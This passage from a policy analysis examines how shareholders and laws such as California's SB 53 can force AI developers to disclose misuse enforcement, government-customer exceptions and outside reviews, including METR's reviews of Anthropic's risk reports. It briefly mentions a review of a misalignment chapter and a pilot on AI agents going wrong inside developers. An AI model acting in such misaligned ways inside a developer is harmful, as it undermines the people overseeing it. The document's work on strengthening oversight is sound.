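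The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold. Five days after that review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

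Companies often have good reasons to withhold information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers move faster. A company answering a shareholder proposal could withhold similar evidence, since these proposals nearly always let it omit proprietary information. Anthropic's redactions are tolerable because METR had the right to disclose that they existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

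The terms of a review matter as much as who conducts it. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of the misalignment chapter entirely, though Jurkovic and colleagues write that it removed nothing. If it had used the veto, shareholders might never have known the review existed. For an earlier assessment, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers read five passages that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They concluded that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence and did not adequately support its conclusion.

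Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access, joining Anthropic in a pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot was about AI agents going wrong inside the developers themselves, so shareholders would learn little from it about how armies and police forces use a model.

### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires some disclosures whether or not a company's board agrees to them. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because the law also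 covers private companies, it applies to OpenAI, which shareholder proposals cannot reach.

SB 53 covers the six subjects unevenly:

| Subject | What SB 53 makes a large developer disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Tests | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Prohibited uses | Restrictions that apply to users generally |
| Enforcement | Nothing |
| Government customers | Nothing about special exceptions |
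| Incidents | Reports to the state; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| Outside review | How far outside evaluators took part |

A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it has to describe and justify the redactions, which is more than most shareholder proposals ask for.

The law's main limit is its focus on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It would not normally cover an army that stores surveillance data on a company's cloud or an immigration agency that uses AI to find people to deport.

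Developers also write their own frameworks. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, complains that Anthropic created a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility and says the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53. They could both be right, since a company that faces penalties for breaking its own rules has a reason to promise less in the legal document than in its voluntary one.

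The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but they report mostly to regulators, who don't have to share what they receive with shareholders.

Flammer thinks mandatory disclosure is likely to be more effective than shareholder activism on climate, because it improves the quality of the information and lets investors compare companies, but suggests that long-term investors pursue both. Pursuing both makes sense for AI too, with laws and proposals covering different information. A law like SB 53 can require every large developer to disclose information about catastrophic risk. Shareholders could add most by filing proposals about enforcement counts and exceptions for government customers, which are close to what the filers at Microsoft and Alphabet have been asking about.

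Congress could change this division. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules, and thinks it was not clearly better than passing nothing. If a federal law overrode SB 53 and required less disclosure, investors would have to ask for information that California now makes developers publish.

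## Wording a proposal that survives exclusion and still yields useful disclosure

Whether shareholders get useful answers about enforcement and exceptions for government customers depends partly on how they word the request.

Suppose a listed AI developer has no controlling founder and sells access to its models to businesses and governments. Armies account for 8% of its sales, and its shareholders have never voted on misuse. It publishes a safety framework, a usage policy and the total number of accounts it closes each year. A shareholder is choosing between three drafts:

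- Draft A, a sales ban: "Shareholders request that the company end all sales of its AI to military customers."
- Draft B, monthly test data: "Shareholders request that the company publish every safety test result each month, in a table giving the model version, the test, the number of attempts and the number of failures."
- Draft C, a misuse report: "Shareholders request that the board publish a yearly report on how it oversees prohibited uses of the company's AI, including enforcement counts by category, the process for granting exceptions, and serious incidents, at reasonable cost and omitting proprietary and security-sensitive material."

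The table estimates how each draft would fare. The SEC's staff no longer rule on proposals, so the columns for Bulletins 14L and 14M now mainly show arguments that each side could make to a judge.

| Draft and objection | Staff under 14L | Staff under 14M | Federal judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: ordinary business | Probably survives | Probably survives | Toss-up |
| A: micromanagement | Toss-up | Probably excluded | Probably survives |
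| A: substantial implementation | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A: vagueness | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| B: ordinary business | Probably survives | Probably survives | Toss-up |
| B: micromanagement | Probably excluded | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| B: substantial implementation | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| B: vagueness | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
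| C: ordinary business | Probably survives | Probably survives | Toss-up |
| C: micromanagement | Probably survives | Narrowly survives | Probably survives |
| C: substantial implementation | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| C: vagueness | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |

### The close calls

The proposal to end military AI sales might do better in court than it would have done with the staff under Staff Legal Bulletin 14M. The staff objected to any proposal that imposed a specific action or outcome, as this one does. But the Commission's 1998 release focuses on intricate detail and questions too complex for shareholders to judge. Whether to sell AI to armies is a hard question but not an intricate one, so a judge who gives the release more weight than the bulletins could let shareholders vote on it.

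The ordinary business exclusion is a bigger problem for the ban in court. A judge who followed *Trinity*, the Wal-Mart gun case, would probably see the choice of customers as the core of the business, though one who found the napalm decision more persuasive probably would not.

A company could try to exclude the ban on a different ground, by arguing that the ban would make it breach existing contracts and so break the law. For example, the Baptists' 2026 proposal to Amazon, which appears in IPJC's *Alignment Report*, cites an investigation that found that Amazon's cloud contract with Israel forbids the company to suspend service, even if Israel breaks the terms of use. Limiting the ban to new contracts would avoid this problem. But even if the board adopted the whole ban, shareholders would learn nothing about how anybody had used the company's AI.

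Draft B fails on micromanagement almost anywhere, and probably should. A developer may run thousands of automated tests a day, and few investors could make sense of the results. The draft also gives the company a reason to run fewer or easier tests, since every failure becomes public within a month. It specifies the columns in detail but never defines "safety test".

The outcome for the misuse report is the hardest to predict. Under 14M, the developer could cite an April 2025 decision about DaVita, a dialysis company. According to a letter from Amazon's lawyers that the SEC published, shareholders had asked DaVita for data on racial and ethnic disparities in health outcomes and an account of its efforts to reduce them. The staff agreed that this was micromanagement. Draft C also combines data with an account of what the company is doing, but it should narrowly avoid exclusion because the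 developer would only have to count things it had done itself, while DaVita would have had to analyse a complicated medical problem.

The same counts help protect draft C from exclusion as substantially implemented. In another letter to the SEC, Amazon's lawyers cited several exclusions on that ground. In one, from 2020, the staff let PPG Industries, a paint maker, exclude a request for a board report on how it carried out its human rights commitments, because several of its other documents already covered the subject. The staff allowed this even though the board had neither written nor approved a report. If draft C covered only board oversight, the hypothetical developer could probably exclude it by pointing to its safety framework and a committee charter. It can't exclude a request for counts by category on that ground, because it has published only a total.

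Draft C doesn't mention any harm, so a judge could decide, as in the Chubb case, that it focuses on a routine task (here, closing accounts). Naming the harms in the resolution itself, such as illegal surveillance or cyberattacks, would make it more like the deforestation proposal that won in Massachusetts.

A proponent doesn't need to be certain of defeating an argument for exclusion, because companies don't exclude every proposal they could. Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) found barely half as many exclusion notices in 2026 as in 2025. Gerber and Gim advise companies that do exclude a proposal to explain their reasons clearly, to limit the backlash. A company could easily explain excluding draft B, but would find it rather awkward to explain excluding draft C.

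### The emptiest report that would do

Now suppose that draft C reaches the ballot and passes, and that the board wants to disclose as little as possible. It could publish this:

> The board takes misuse very seriously. Its Risk Committee receives regular updates from management. In 2027 the company took 61,204 enforcement actions, of which 60,950 were for violations of its terms of service and 254 were for other reasons. Senior staff may grant exceptions to the usage policy after careful review. There were no serious incidents. We have omitted proprietary and security-sensitive material.

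This covers every item in the draft and gives exact figures, but readers would learn little from them because spamming and an army's spying on civilians would both count as violations of the terms of service.

Real disclosures can also start with generic claims. The OECD's voluntary framework includes a question about how developers identify risks such as misuse. Amazon's answer begins by listing "technical safeguards, policy controls, and continuous evaluation processes", which almost any developer could claim to have.

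A few extra phrases would make the empty report impossible, or at least force the board to leave a visible gap:

| Problem in the empty report | Phrase to add | Exclusion risk it brings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors get "regular updates" | "which decisions require board approval" | Small |
| The categories mean nothing | "by category of the company's usage policy" | Very small, since the company wrote the categories |
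| Warnings and closed accounts look the same | "separating warnings from closed accounts" | Small |
| The company can shrink its counts by allowing more uses | "changes to the usage policy" | Very small |
| Readers can't tell whether exceptions are rare | "the number of exceptions granted" | Moderate, from micromanagement |
| Readers can't tell whether armies get exceptions | "showing government customers separately" | Moderate, and it invites objections about secrecy |
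| Nothing was "serious" | "with the company's definition of a serious incident" | Very small |
| Nobody knows what is missing | "describing the kinds of information omitted" | Small |

Letting the company define a serious incident works better than defining it in the proposal. A company would be embarrassed to publish a definition that left out illegal surveillance, and shareholders could quote it in their next proposal. If the proposal instead borrowed its definition from SB 53, which focuses on catastrophes, the company could truthfully report no incidents in a year when a police force used its models to track protesters.

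A proposal can also ask the board to "evaluate the effectiveness" of its safeguards, but this wording doesn't ensure that the company will report results. When shareholders asked Amazon about the effectiveness of its human rights policies, its lawyers cited audit results, some of them unflattering. But they also cited training in seven languages on modern slavery, which shows effort but is little evidence that the policies worked.

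A company's lawyers would present the table's eight phrases together as a request for an "intricately detailed" report, even though each phrase alone would look harmless.

### Reasonable cost and proprietary information

Nearly every request for a report contains some version of "at reasonable cost and omitting proprietary information". These phrases don't protect a proposal from exclusion, because cost and secrecy are not themselves grounds for exclusion. In 2026 Amazon excluded the request about its human rights policies and another about health benefits, although each contained both phrases. The phrases are more useful against the board's opposing statement, because it is harder to tell investors that a report would be too expensive or reveal secrets when the proponents have already ruled out both.

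"At reasonable cost" does little harm. The board decides what is reasonable, but it could refuse an advisory request anyway. The wording about omissions needs more care, because the company also decides what is proprietary, and some proponents give it much more room than others:

- The Alphabet filers behind the training data proposal let the company omit "proprietary or legally privileged information", according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Privilege mainly protects communications with lawyers, so this gives up little.
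- The filers of Amazon's human rights proposal allowed it to omit "confidential" information as well. Nearly everything a company hasn't published is confidential in some sense.
- The filers of the health benefits proposal also gave up "litigation strategy and legal compliance information". The part about litigation is sensible, since a company may exclude a proposal that would interfere with a lawsuit. But a developer could describe most of its work on misuse as legal compliance.

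Sometimes a proposal's exception for proprietary information covers most of what the proponent wants. In a filing for Amazon's 2027 meeting, SOC Investment Group (2026) requests a report on the company's return on its investments in AI data centres, models and labs, and the future revenue it would need to match its past returns. The report should omit proprietary information, and Amazon would very likely say that its revenue targets are proprietary.

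"Security-sensitive" in draft C has a similar problem. It could mean instructions for bypassing a filter or anything military. "Details that would help people evade safeguards" covers the dangerous information and leaves the company less room to withhold the rest.

### Gaps at Alphabet, misalignment at Amazon

The investors behind Alphabet's Proposal 11 and the Baptists at Amazon had similar worries about government customers but worded their requests differently.

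A proposal can ask about risks to the company or about harm to others. Alphabet's investors asked about risks to Alphabet, whereas the Baptists asked whether customers' use of Amazon's technology "contributes to human rights violations or violates international humanitarian law" (*Customer Due Diligence*, 2024). Asking about risks to the company seems safer under 14M because it links the issue to the business, but the proponent still has to show that the underlying issue is significant. This is because the staff said in a 2009 bulletin that they would look past the word "risk" to whatever gave rise to it, and Amazon's lawyers relied on this against the health benefits proposal.

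A report limited to risks to the company may also omit harm to other people. For example, a surveillance contract can badly harm the people being watched while posing little risk to the seller. The request about training data covered both kinds of risk by asking about risks to Alphabet's operations and finances "and to public welfare". That phrase probably won the proposal fewer votes than its subject and the backing of ISS did.

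**Named customers or a general policy.** Neither group named a customer in the request itself, and both mentioned Israel, and in Amazon's case US immigration agencies, only in the supporting statement. This is probably the best arrangement, since the examples show why the issue matters at the company without turning the request into a complaint about one contract. In Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026), the lead filer at Alphabet called the request "jurisdiction-agnostic" and noted that it did not seek a specific assessment of the Israeli contract. But Alphabet could therefore have carried out the request without mentioning that contract.

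General wording can also make a proposal easier for a board to sidestep. In Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the board answered investors' concern about government profiling by noting that Alphabet doesn't use race, religion or sexual orientation to personalise advertisements. It also cited the figures Alphabet has published since 2010 on official requests for users' data. Those figures are useful, but they cover governments that demand data from Google, and the investors were also worried about governments that buy from it. Alphabet headed the item "Report on Data Privacy". The board's reply would have been much harder to give if the request had included the words "government customers".

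In their 2026 proposal, the Baptists asked Amazon to "list and explain" actual instances of misalignment. This is bolder than the request from Alphabet's investors, who asked how gaps "could lead" to harm, because a company can answer that by describing its controls. But the Baptists left the list to the board's discretion, presumably to avoid a charge of micromanagement. They also needed Amazon to decide that it had broken its own principles. Few boards would put that in writing, since a plaintiff could quote it, and with principles as broad as "fairness" they would seldom have to.

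Draft C's counts avoid this difficulty. A company can report that it closed 40 accounts for illegal surveillance without admitting wrongdoing, and readers can draw their own conclusions.

Amazon excluded the proposal as a resubmission. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) describes it as a request for a report on "customer due diligence", a phrase that comes from the 2024 version and doesn't appear in the excluded proposal. Amazon may have been right about the overlap, but the description made it look more obvious than it was. Draft C would face the same objection at Amazon, however well it was worded, until the 2024 vote is too old to count.

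### Secrets, security and classified contracts

Alphabet's board argued that the "separate, bespoke report" requested in Proposal 11 would duplicate what Alphabet already published. It didn't argue that the proposal would expose secrets. A board would find it harder to claim duplication against draft C, so it might cite confidentiality instead.

The trade secret objection is the easiest to answer. A competitor might learn something from a detailed account of how the developer detects misuse, but little from the number of accounts it closed for fraud. Anthropic already publishes counts of banned accounts, apparently without revealing trade secrets. Disclosing exceptions is riskier, because a customer may have negotiated special terms that rivals would like to see. The draft requests only the process for granting exceptions, so the company could leave out the terms.

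Security is a better objection. Suppose the developer reports closing 9,000 accounts for fraud and three for seeking help with cyberattacks. A hacker might conclude that the company is bad at spotting hackers, but could also conclude that few people try, and can find out more by opening an account and testing it. Yearly figures are out of date by the time anyone reads them, and the company could delay reporting an incident until it has fixed the cause. Very small categories still carry some risk, which the company could reduce by merging them and saying so.

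Naming military customers is riskier. Zevin notes that during the war with Iran in 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard publicly identified Alphabet's assets in the Middle East as possible drone targets. Zevin uses this to argue for more disclosure, but a company could respond that listing the armies it serves might endanger its staff. This is another reason to ask for totals, which don't identify customers or buildings.

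Classified contracts are the hardest case. The law may forbid the developer to describe what an army does with its models, or sometimes even to confirm that a contract exists. The developer's directors may not have clearance to see the details. No wording can get around these limits, and a proposal that appeared to require disclosing classified information would give the company a good argument for exclusion. The proposal therefore has to let the company omit whatever the law forbids it to publish.

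A shareholder can still ask about the limits of the secrecy around classified work. The company could explain who reviews that work, whether any director is allowed to see it, and whether the usage policy applies to it. It could also give the number of exceptions as a range, as US law already allows companies to do for national security demands for user data. Investors would want more detail, but they would learn roughly how much is withheld, which a statement like "we comply with the law" doesn't tell them.

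Companies also object that figures on account closures would be misleading. If closures double, the developer may have attracted more criminals or become better at catching them. That is a fair objection to any single year's figures, but it is also a reason to include an explanation, and several years of figures would be easier to interpret.

Amazon tells its shareholders that the costs of carrying out proposals significantly outweigh the benefits "in the vast majority of cases". That may be true of a proposal that requires a new study by outside consultants, but a developer that enforces its rules should already know how many accounts it has closed and why. Investors would probably want to know if it doesn't.

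### A better draft C

With the most useful additions, the misuse report becomes:

> Shareholders request that the board publish, at reasonable cost, a yearly report on how it oversees the risk that customers, including governments, use the company's AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or violence that its policies prohibit. The report should list changes to the company's usage policy and give enforcement actions by policy category, separating warnings from closed accounts. It should also explain who may grant exceptions and roughly how many they granted, describe serious incidents, and state how the company defines a serious incident. The report may omit trade secrets, details that would help people evade safeguards, and anything the law forbids the company to publish, but it should describe the kinds of information omitted.

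The draft takes up about 110 of the 500 words, which leaves room for evidence about the particular company. It omits separate figures on government customers because requesting them would cause the most problems over secrecy, and the figure for exceptions should capture some of the same information. The supporting statement can suggest that the company disclose which contracts reach the board. Zevin raised that question in a campaign letter after filing, so Alphabet could have done everything in the resolution without answering it.

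A company could more easily challenge the new version as micromanagement than the original, but it would have a harder time arguing that the proposal is only about routine account closures. The new version would probably still reach the ballot. If the proponent's lawyer thought it too detailed, the split between warnings and closed accounts should be cut first. The number of exceptions should be cut last, because a company can publish a strict policy and then quietly excuse its largest customers from it.
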